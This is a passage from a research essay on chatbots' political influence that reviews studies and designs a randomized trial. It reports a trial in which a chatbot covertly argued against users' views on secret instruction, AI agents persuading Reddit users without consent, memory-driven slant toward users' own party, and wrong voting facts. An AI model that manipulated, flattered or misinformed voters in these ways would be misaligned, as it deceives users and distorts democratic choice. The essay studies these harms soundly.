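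The voter had asked for strategic options, so the advice was not unprompted. Whether it was good advice depends on the polls. If Bass was already safe, a vote for Raman would have done more to keep Pratt out of the top two. A friend could have made the same mistake, but the chatbot may have been advising thousands of other voters in the city, so a mistake in its reasoning could have reached many of them at once.

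ChatGPT was more cautious with Adam Johnson, the West Virginian who spent hours on his ballot. It said it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could compare candidates by criteria he chose. On immigration, it described Senator Shelley Moore Capito's record in some detail. It had less to say about her challenger, Rachel Fetty Anderson, because she had published less, and it declined to assume that she held standard Democratic positions. This seems honest, but it could still favour incumbents, who have longer records to describe. News coverage has a similar imbalance, so chatbots don't necessarily add to that advantage.

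Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might select points that reinforce the way someone already leans, "so you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world." This effect would be hard to detect in most persuasion trials, which measure the direction of people's opinions but not their confidence.

Practical questions have clearer right answers, and chatbots don't always give them. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), published the day before the midterms, reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. Testers for States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) asked the free version of ChatGPT and Google's AI search basic questions, such as how to register, in six swing states. CyberScoop reports that they collected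 nearly a thousand responses over two rounds, in 2025 and 2026. States United says that, despite improvements, the tools directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

That is a poor result for a question with an official answer, but failing to recommend the website isn't the same as giving a wrong date. To estimate the added harm, the testers would also have had to put the same questions to a search engine without AI and to the friends and relatives voters would otherwise ask, some of whom would also have got the registration deadline wrong.

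Among Americans who ever get news from chatbots, 57 percent told Pew that they come across inaccurate information there at least sometimes. In the British survey from 2024, 87 percent of people who had used chatbots for political information considered them accurate. Both findings could be right, since a mostly accurate source can still contain occasional errors, but neither accounts for errors that users didn't notice.

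About 40 percent of the same British users of chatbots for political information said that chatbots had influenced their voting intentions. Most of those said that chatbots had encouraged them to vote rather than discouraged them. People are poor judges of what changed their minds, so these answers are better evidence that users took the conversations seriously than of how many votes changed.

### Reddit before and after ChatGPT

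*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) studies how chatbots change what people say to each other, which surveys and audits can't show. It compares millions of comments posted in Reddit's largest political forum before and after the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, using the earlier comments as the counterfactual baseline. Unlike a trial that assigns individuals, this design can capture interference, because it includes people who never used ChatGPT but replied to those who did.

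The researchers scored each comment by how often it used words and phrases typical of liberal or conservative speeches in Congress in 2021. After the release, liberal authors wrote more liberal comments and conservative authors more conservative ones. The average change was enough to move the median author on each side into the most extreme 30 percent of that side. Comments also became less toxic, by enough to move a median comment to about the 20th percentile of toxicity.

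Wang and colleagues attribute the ideological shift to comments that people wrote with a language model. These comments tended to echo the post they were answering. The researchers couldn't observe who used ChatGPT, so they inferred it from signs such as a comment's length and how predictable its wording was. The shift was concentrated among less active users, whose comments showed more of these signs. Civility improved more widely, including in comments that people seemed to have written without a model.

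A before-and-after study assumes that nothing else relevant changed, but several things did that autumn. The midterms had taken place three weeks earlier, Donald Trump had just announced his candidacy for 2024, and Elon Musk had bought Twitter about a month before, which may have sent some of its users elsewhere. If the comparison runs into the middle of 2023, it also includes the dispute over Reddit's charges for outside apps, when moderators closed many forums in protest. Wang and colleagues report several tests suggesting that neither the midterms nor platform-wide trends explain the results. A change specific to this forum, such as stricter moderation, is harder to rule out and could have reduced hostility even if ChatGPT had no effect.

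The measure of slant raises another doubt. Language models write longer and more formal comments than most Reddit users, and their prose is probably more like a speech in Congress. If a user asked ChatGPT to polish a liberal comment, it might score as more liberal even though the opinion in it hadn't changed. This would produce the same pattern, with the largest shift among the people whose comments looked most like a model's.

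On the other hand, when researchers classify people by their earlier comments, those who looked unusually partisan tend to look more moderate later, simply by chance. That would have worked against the finding, but Wang and colleagues still found movement away from the center. The study is reasonable evidence that the forum's language changed around the time ChatGPT arrived, but much weaker evidence that ChatGPT made anyone's beliefs more extreme, because people can post text a chatbot wrote without believing it.

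### Readers who adjust

People may also respond to AI by changing where they get their news. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2025), Campante, Durante, Hagemeister and Sen report a field experiment with the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a large German newspaper. The newspaper showed a random group of readers how hard it is to tell real images from AI-generated ones. Those readers became more worried about misinformation and trusted news sources less, including the Süddeutsche Zeitung. Yet they visited its website and app about 2.5 percent more often, and five months later slightly more of them were still subscribers.

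The researchers favour the explanation that a reliable source becomes more valuable as fakes become more common, even to readers who trust everything a little less. If so, a comparison that holds the rest of people's media use fixed could overstate the harm of AI misinformation, because some people would respond by turning to better sources. But the participants already read a respected newspaper, and people without such a source might react to the same lesson by giving up on news altogether.

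### The 2024 elections and the growth since

Simon and Altay argue that generative AI mattered little in the elections of 2024, despite predictions of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". Part of their case is that party loyalty, often formed early in life, filters what voters hear, and that even enormous campaigns barely move them. In the campaign-wide experiment by Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, an average of 754 ads per person had minimal effects on persuadable voters. Simon and Altay also cite an analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at telling true news from false and tend to doubt true stories more than they believe false ones.

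The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We looked at 78 election deepfakes* argues that AI makes misinformation cheaper to produce but not to distribute, and that distribution has always been the limiting factor.

2024 may have been too early to judge the effect of chatbots. About half of American adults now use them, up from a third that year, and the share who get news from them at least sometimes rose by two thirds between 2025 and 2026. Some newer models are also more persuasive, such as the later version of GPT-4o in the British experiments. The argument about distribution applies much better to fake videos and campaign bots than to an assistant that millions of people choose to consult.

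This reply is right that the 2024 results can't show what will happen later, but more chatbot use doesn't by itself mean much more harm. Simon and Altay's evidence that voters are hard to persuade still applies to people who ask a chatbot about a candidate they already know. Their case is weaker for ballot measures and minor races, where voters can rely less on party loyalty and have heard fewer of the arguments.

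An election in which nothing dramatic happened is also weak evidence that assistants have no effect. If 8 percent of voters consulted an assistant and it moved them by 1 point on average, the overall shift would be 0.08 points, before subtracting the shift other sources would have caused anyway. Observers looking for a flood of deepfakes would have missed an effect of that size in 2024 and would miss it in the 2026 results too.

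## Designing a trial that measures the added harm

A randomized trial with enough people and the right comparison groups could detect whether an assistant shifts its users' political views by a point. No completed trial seems to have compared the political views of people who have a chatbot in everyday life with those of people who don't, though several have made part of that comparison.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports the closest existing trial. The trial assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot instructed to argue secretly against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used the same chatbot without that instruction. The third also used the chatbot without the instruction, then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved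 attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument. The experiment is the best evidence yet on how much forced exposure inflates results. But all three groups had a chatbot, so it measured only what a secret instruction adds. A chatbot that slanted its answers on many subjects would have had more chances to persuade. The small effect is also uncertain, with a margin of error of about 0.04 if the groups were equal in size and people's earlier answers explained 75 percent of the variation in their later ones.

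*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, but the trial did not measure political views. *AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information* (Eke and colleagues, 2026) is a registered trial that does measure them, with about 3,000 university students in Benin around the presidential election of April 2026. A third of the students get no intervention. The rest get free access to a general-purpose chatbot on WhatsApp, and half of those also get a fact-checking chatbot. The trial is due to end in June 2027.

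*Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes following 600 to 900 people for six months and comparing chatbot users with people who keep using their normal media. With 200 to 300 people in each of its three groups, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.23 to 0.28 standard deviations or larger, which is far more than Kalla found after eight weeks. The design below keeps the usual-media group and adds what would be needed to measure a smaller effect and judge whether it is harmful.

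### Eight groups

Regular users and non-users need separate trials because starting and stopping use of a source can have effects of different sizes, as the experiments on X's algorithm showed. Researchers would recruit both about three months before an election and randomly assign the participants in each trial to four groups.

| Group | Non-users | Regular users |
|---|---|---|
| Usual media | Carry on as before | Carry on as before, chatbot included |
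| Chatbot changed | Get encouragement to start | Get paid to stop |
| Search | Get the same encouragement to use a search engine | Get paid to stop, with encouragement to search |
| Static guide | Get an official ballot guide | Get paid to stop, and get the guide |

Our California voter regularly uses a chatbot, so she keeps using it if she is assigned to the usual-media group. The counterfactual baseline for regular users like her is therefore the people who stop using their chatbots, while the baseline for non-users is the usual-media group.

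The search and guide groups show how the chatbot compares with particular alternatives. Luettgau and colleagues used a search group in their British trial. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) reports a trial in which about 4,300 people in the United States, India and Singapore judged the accuracy of news headlines and images. Participants got either no help, a set of links, a static explanation or a chatbot, and took a second test without help about a week later. Among regular users, the guide group also shows whether sending everyone a guide would help if a government restricted political chatbots.

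The guide group and the usual-media group may differ less than they appear to. In the BallotBot trial by Ash and colleagues, 89 percent of the Californians said they had received the official guide, and 54 percent of those usually or always read it. So nearly half of the usual-media group would read the guide anyway.

### What encouragement identifies

Researchers can't make people use a chatbot for three months, and if they required political conversations, they would again be studying forced exposure. In an encouragement design, they randomly choose who gets an offer, such as a free subscription and a short lesson in using the chatbot, and let people decide whether and how to use it.

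Suppose half of the encouraged non-users start using a chatbot, and 10 percent of the usual-media group start on their own. After the election, 20.4 percent of the encouraged group and 20.0 percent of the usual-media group hold a certain false belief about a ballot measure, so the offer raised false belief by 0.4 percentage points. Dividing that by the 40-point difference in use, as Allcott and colleagues did for Facebook, gives an effect of 1 percentage point from using a chatbot.

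This figure is the effect on compliers, the people who use a chatbot only if they get the offer. It may not apply to the 10 percent who would have started anyway, who are probably keener on the technology, or to the half who turned the offer down. That limits its use for judging what chatbots have already done, since most current users started without anyone paying them. It is more relevant to the people who adopt chatbots next.

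The division assumes that the offer doesn't discourage anyone from using chatbots and that, as in the Facebook experiment, it affects people's politics only through their use. Some incentives could easily affect politics in other ways. Eke and colleagues encourage use with quizzes that pay students for correct answers. If the quizzes also make students follow the news more closely, some of what they learn won't come from the chatbot. The search group in the design above gets the same encouragement, so comparing it with the chatbot group removes most of this problem. Researchers could also reward people for asking the chatbot about anything and let them decide whether to discuss politics.

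Stronger incentives raise uptake but can create habits that people would not form unpaid. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes bonuses of $5 to $10 a week for chatting on at least five days, and participants who chatted on fewer than four risked being dropped. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and Marshall (2025) encouraged Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow five progressive creators for five months. They could check whether money changed the result because they randomized whether people got a recommendation alone or with a financial incentive. If a chatbot trial found much the same effect per new user with and without payment, the paid version would be a more convincing guide to ordinary use.

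### Logs of what everyone reads

The surveys in the previous section couldn't measure displacement, but a trial can if it records what every group reads. Suppose that over three months the encouraged group averages 1.6 political chatbot conversations per person and the usual-media group averages 0.4. Suppose the encouraged group also does 0.72 fewer political searches per person. The offer added 1.2 conversations and removed 0.72 searches, so d in the displacement formula is 0.72 ÷ 1.2, or 0.6. Because a randomly assigned offer caused both changes, this estimates what chatbots replace without relying on anyone's memory.

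Counting sessions is crude, since one long conversation may replace five articles. Researchers should also record how long participants spend reading and save the text they see. They can then apply the same fact-checking standard to the chatbot's replies and to what the usual-media group read.

A browser extension can do much of this work on a computer, but it won't record what people see on a phone or television, or what they hear in conversation. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 7.7 percent of the written comments from people who gave up AI mentioned turning to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from a chatbot. A short weekly survey would record some of what the extension misses.

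People may behave differently if they know a researcher will read their conversations. The companion chatbot study asked for consent to collect transcripts only at the end, so people chatted more naturally. But anyone can refuse at that point, and those with the most personal conversations seem most likely to do so. The six-month proposal would store only the topic of each question, which protects privacy but leaves no way to check whether the answers were true. A reasonable compromise is to record topics for everyone and full political conversations for a random subset who agree to it separately at the start. If the subset asks about politics less often than everyone else, the recording has changed their behaviour.

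### Several months of follow-up

Researchers need to survey participants before the trial starts, every month until the election, just after the vote, and three and six months later. The later surveys let them measure effects that build up slowly or fade.

Some harms may appear only when people don't have access to the chatbot. According to MIT's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, people who relied on AI to verify facts over a month got worse at spotting misinformation without it. The regular users who stop may therefore do badly on a fact test in the first weeks because they are out of practice. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that the chatbot had been improving their knowledge, when relying on it had weakened their ability to check facts. Testing people both with and without their usual sources, and again some months after stopping, would help to separate the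 effect of losing access to the chatbot from the effect of weakened skills.

Dropout that differs between groups can bias a long trial more than researchers might expect. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, 85.9 percent of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74.3 percent of the one-day group. People who stopped for two weeks could earn a bonus of $80, compared with $5.71 for the one-day group, which may explain the gap. If the extra people who stayed in the better-paid group scored 0.2 standard deviations higher on the outcome than the rest, they would make up about 14 percent of that group's completers and raise its average by 0.027 standard deviations. That is nearly as large as the effect Kalla measured. Researchers should pay every group the same for completing surveys, and perhaps pay the usual-media group extra for something harmless, such as keeping a diary of what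 they read.

### How many people

A common rule for comparing two groups of equal size is:

people per group = 15.7 ÷ d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations (unrelated to the d for displacement). The number 15.7 is set for 80 percent power, which means that if the true effect is d, the trial has an 80 percent chance of finding a significant result at the usual 5 percent level. It comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the power. Because d is squared, detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people.

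| What the trial must detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| An effect of 0.10 | 1,570 |
| An effect of 0.02 | 39,250 |
| 0.02, when earlier answers explain 75% of the variance | 9,800 |
| 0.02 among compliers, when the offer also changes use by only 40 points | 61,000 |

The sample in the third row is smaller because much of the variation between people existed before the trial, and researchers can adjust for it. If earlier answers and other traits explain 75 percent of the variance, only a quarter remains, so a quarter of the sample is enough. That 75 percent is optimistic for a ballot measure that people hadn't heard of in August. Researchers would do better to ask several questions on each subject and average the answers, which reduces random error.

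The saving disappears in the last row. If only 40 percent of people change whether they use a chatbot, an effect of 0.02 on them averages out to 0.008 across the group, so the sample has to be 1 ÷ 0.40², or 6.25, times as large.

A trial of regular users needs fewer people. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, 81 percent of the people in the two-week group who finished complied fully, so the payment changed use by about 80 percentage points. At that rate, detecting an effect of 0.02 takes about 15,300 people per group. But at the $40 a week that Zhao and colleagues offered, 12 weeks would cost $480 a person, or more than $7 million for each group paid to stop.

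With the same assumptions, detecting an effect of 0.10 would take about 2,450 people in each group of non-users and 610 in each group of regular users, or about 12,000 in total. That is fewer than the Facebook half of the 2020 deactivation experiment. Detecting 0.02 in all eight groups would take about 300,000. These figures apply only to comparisons with usual media. Comparing chatbots with search engines would take more people, because the two probably differ less from each other than either does from nothing.

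### A smallest harm that matters

Researchers can't prove that an effect is exactly zero, so they have to state before the trial starts how much harm would matter. If they choose that threshold after seeing the results, they can make almost any null result look reassuring.

It helps to base the threshold for unacceptable harm on an outcome people care about. Suppose a panel decides that a chatbot does unacceptable harm if it leaves an additional 0.5 percent of the electorate believing something false about a ballot measure. About half of American adults use chatbots, so that is 1 percentage point among users. When about half of people hold a belief, its standard deviation is 50 points, so 1 point is 0.02 standard deviations. A panel that would tolerate 2.5 percent of the electorate could use a threshold of 0.10 and a far smaller trial. Choosing the threshold is as much a political decision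 as a statistical one, so the developer shouldn't make it alone.

To test whether the harm is below the threshold, researchers calculate a 90 percent confidence interval and check whether its upper end is below the threshold. This rule gives them at most a 5 percent chance of clearing a chatbot whose true harm is at the threshold. If the threshold is 1 point, an interval from −0.5 to +0.7 supports the claim that the harm is too small to matter. An interval from −2.3 to +2.5 is inconclusive, although an ordinary significance test would find no significant effect in either case. An interval from +0.3 to +0.9 excludes zero, so the chatbot does some harm, but less than the threshold the panel set.

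If the true added harm is zero, this test needs 12.4 ÷ d² people per group before the adjustments, somewhat fewer than under the earlier rule. With a threshold of 0.02 among compliers, the same covariates, and the 40-point difference in uptake, it needs about 48,000 per group. If the true added harm is instead 0.01, half the threshold, the trial has to distinguish 0.01 from 0.02 and needs about 193,000.

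The same procedure should cover each kind of harm in the plan, such as false beliefs, hostility and turnout, with its own threshold.

### Households and regions

If our voter stops using her chatbot but her husband keeps using his, he may tell her what he reads there about the measure. To detect this, researchers can randomize households, encouraging both adults to stop in some, only one in others, and neither in the rest. They can then compare husbands whose wives alone were encouraged with husbands in households where neither was, to measure how a partner's chatbot use affects a person.

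People who live together tend to think alike, so two of them provide less information than two strangers. The sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of people surveyed in each cluster and ρ is how strongly their outcomes correlate. For couples with a correlation of 0.4, the factor is 1.4.

The factor by which the sample must grow is much larger for whole towns, even if neighbours barely resemble each other. With 500 people surveyed per town and a correlation of only 0.01 between neighbours, it is about 6. Detecting an effect of 0.10 would then take about 30 towns of non-users in each group, which a determined government might manage. Detecting an effect of 0.02 would take about 735. Researchers would also have to offer the chatbot to a large share of each town, not only the people they survey, or local conversation would hardly change.

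A good compromise is to vary the share of people who get the offer from town to town, for example none in some towns, a quarter in others and three quarters in the rest. If people without the offer hold more false beliefs in the towns where three quarters got it than in the other towns, the chatbots are affecting people who may never have opened one. This design still doesn't provide the whole-system baseline.

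### Heavy users

Most people in a chatbot trial won't use the chatbot much. In a four-week trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) found that participants spent an average of 5.32 minutes a day on ChatGPT, though a few spent far longer. If a chatbot misled only the heaviest 5 percent of users, by 0.2 standard deviations, the average effect would be 0.01 standard deviations, and even the trial with 300,000 people would probably fail to detect it.

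Studying the heavy users directly takes far fewer people. Detecting an effect of 0.2 takes only about 390 per group, before any adjustment. To find 780 such people, researchers would have to screen about 16,000 regular users and recruit all the heaviest ones. They must identify the heavy users from logs kept before the random assignment, because the treatment may itself turn some people into heavy users during the trial. Comparing those people with heavy users in another group would bring back the selection problem.

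Nobody knows which non-users will become heavy users. Researchers could guess from how much political news people already read, but this part of the trial would be less reliable.

### A product that keeps changing

Ash and colleagues ran a dated version of GPT-4o mini, so they knew exactly which model their participants used. A person using ChatGPT at home gets whichever version OpenAI is serving that day. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) criticize most studies for treating a language model as a stable, uniform stimulus, even though each answer depends on what the user has typed and on processes the researchers can't see. They call for standards for reporting prompts.

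A trial needs to record more than the version, because two people can get different answers from the same one. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports an audit at Princeton in the last days before the midterms. In the audit, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races sent the same political questions through their own accounts, twice with the chatbot's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. In preliminary results, turning the memory on moved the slant of the answers by 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party. The chatbot endorsed a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, so the slant seems to come from what the answers emphasized.

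A trial needs a record of the model version, the memory settings and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, which the user doesn't see). Researchers could also use test accounts to ask the product the same political questions every day, which would reveal many changes to it even if the developer didn't announce them.

If the developer changes the model halfway through the trial, the comparison between randomly assigned groups remains valid, but the result averages the effects of two versions. Researchers who know the date of the change can estimate the effect before and after it. It would help if the developer registered each change with an outside body beforehand, giving the time, the users affected and the reason. The outside body could keep commercial details sealed until the trial ended. Freezing the model for the whole trial would avoid the problem, but by the end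 researchers would be studying a version that hardly anyone else still used.

### Consent and the risk to an election

Kalla's result depends on participants not knowing what the chatbot was doing, but secrecy without consent can go badly. University of Zurich researchers had AI agents argue with people on a Reddit forum without telling them they were in a study, and the forum's moderators objected to the unauthorized experiment. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the tactics the agents used before the researchers discontinued the experiment.

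The trial proposed here needs much less secrecy because it studies assistants as they are. Participants can know that it concerns AI and politics, and they can leave at any time. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* combined the online behaviour of consenting participants with several waves of surveys and still found a significant effect on polarization, so an open trial can detect an effect. But consent limits who takes part. It may also make people in the usual-media group warier of their own chatbots, which would make the measured harm too small.

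Some questions would require deceiving participants. To learn how much damage an assistant would do if its developer had secretly told it to favour one party, researchers would have to build such an assistant. They could limit the harm by having it make only truthful arguments about an obscure policy and by explaining everything to participants afterwards, but then they would learn less about the worst case, in which a chatbot lies about a close election.

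Even an honest trial could affect an election. If researchers encouraged 61,000 Californians to start using a chatbot, 40 percent of them did so because of the offer, and each of those new users became 1 percentage point more likely to vote no, the trial would produce about 244 extra no votes. That is trivial across the state but could decide a city council race. Randomizing by town concentrates the extra votes, so trials that do this should avoid places with close local races.

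Zhao and colleagues' participants mostly used AI for productivity, and many people couldn't give it up at work for three months. Researchers could block only political questions, which would make it easier to recruit typical users. But the trial would then miss politics that comes up in passing, for example while someone is getting help with an essay.

### Who holds the data

As Tucker and Allen note, testing a platform's features in real life generally requires the platform's help, which researchers rarely get. The same is true of chatbots. According to *Long-term Measurements* (2026), companies own much of the data on how people use chatbots in ordinary life, and researchers must otherwise rely on conversations that users have published or donated. Researchers can observe real behaviour in donated logs, but without random assignment they can't determine what the chatbot caused.

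Researchers can stay independent by building their own chatbot, as Kalla and the BallotBot team did, which lets them control its instructions and see every conversation. But people who already have a favourite assistant may keep using it, and a new chatbot has none of their history, so it can't reproduce the slant that the Princeton audit found. With a browser extension, which the audit used, researchers can study the real product without the company's permission. However, participants in the audit could hide any part of an answer before sharing it. This is fair to them, but it could remove some of the most personal and persuasive passages.

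The strongest reason to work with a developer is sample size. An independent team could probably recruit the 12,000 people needed to detect an effect of 0.10, but it would struggle to find the 15,300 regular users per group needed to detect 0.02. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 people to find 1,250 who met their criteria. At that rate, filling four groups of 15,300 would require screening nearly 390,000 people. A large developer could invite that many users in an afternoon, and its logs would also cover phone use.

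In return, the developer gains influence over which questions the researchers ask and when the trial runs, as Meta did in 2020. It could also make its product more careful while the trial lasted. The researchers can protect themselves with a few conditions:

- An outside body assigns people to groups and keeps the raw data.
- The researchers publish their plan and thresholds first, and the developer has no veto over the results.
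- The developer registers every change to the model, the system prompt and the political rules.
- A few thousand participants also install an independent extension, so that researchers can check the developer's logs against their own.

A developer might refuse these terms, and then a regulator would have to impose them or accept the smaller trial.

A chatbot company's cooperation helps much less with recruiting non-users, because the company can't reach them through its own product. The full version of the trial would need about 245,000 non-users, and Zhao and colleagues expect people who don't use AI to become harder to find. So researchers may one day measure small effects of giving up a chatbot. The effect of starting to use one is closer to the added harm, but there they will probably only be able to rule out effects of 0.10 or more. They should run the trial of starting use soon, while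 there are still enough non-users to recruit.

The table matches claims that people make about chatbots with the designs that could support them.

| Claim | Design it requires |
|---|---|
| This chatbot can change minds | Random assignment to a persuasive conversation or a placebo |
| It misleads people more than a search or a guide does | Random assignment to each source with equal encouragement, and tests of what people believe afterwards |
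| A hidden instruction makes it more harmful | The same chatbot with and without the instruction, in everyday use |
| Starting to use it harms people | Encouragement for non-users, a usual-media group and months of follow-up |
| Taking it away would reduce harm | Payment for regular users to stop, and a usual-media group that keeps the chatbot |
| It replaces worse sources | A usual-media trial with logs and fact-checks of what both groups read |
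| It does serious harm to a few people | A separate sample of heavy users, chosen before random assignment |
| It harms people who don't use it | Randomization by household or region, with different shares of people getting the offer |
| Its added harm is too small to matter | A threshold published in advance, and an interval that lies wholly below it |
| Society is worse off because chatbots exist | No single trial; an estimate that combines regional trials with stated assumptions about campaigns and media |
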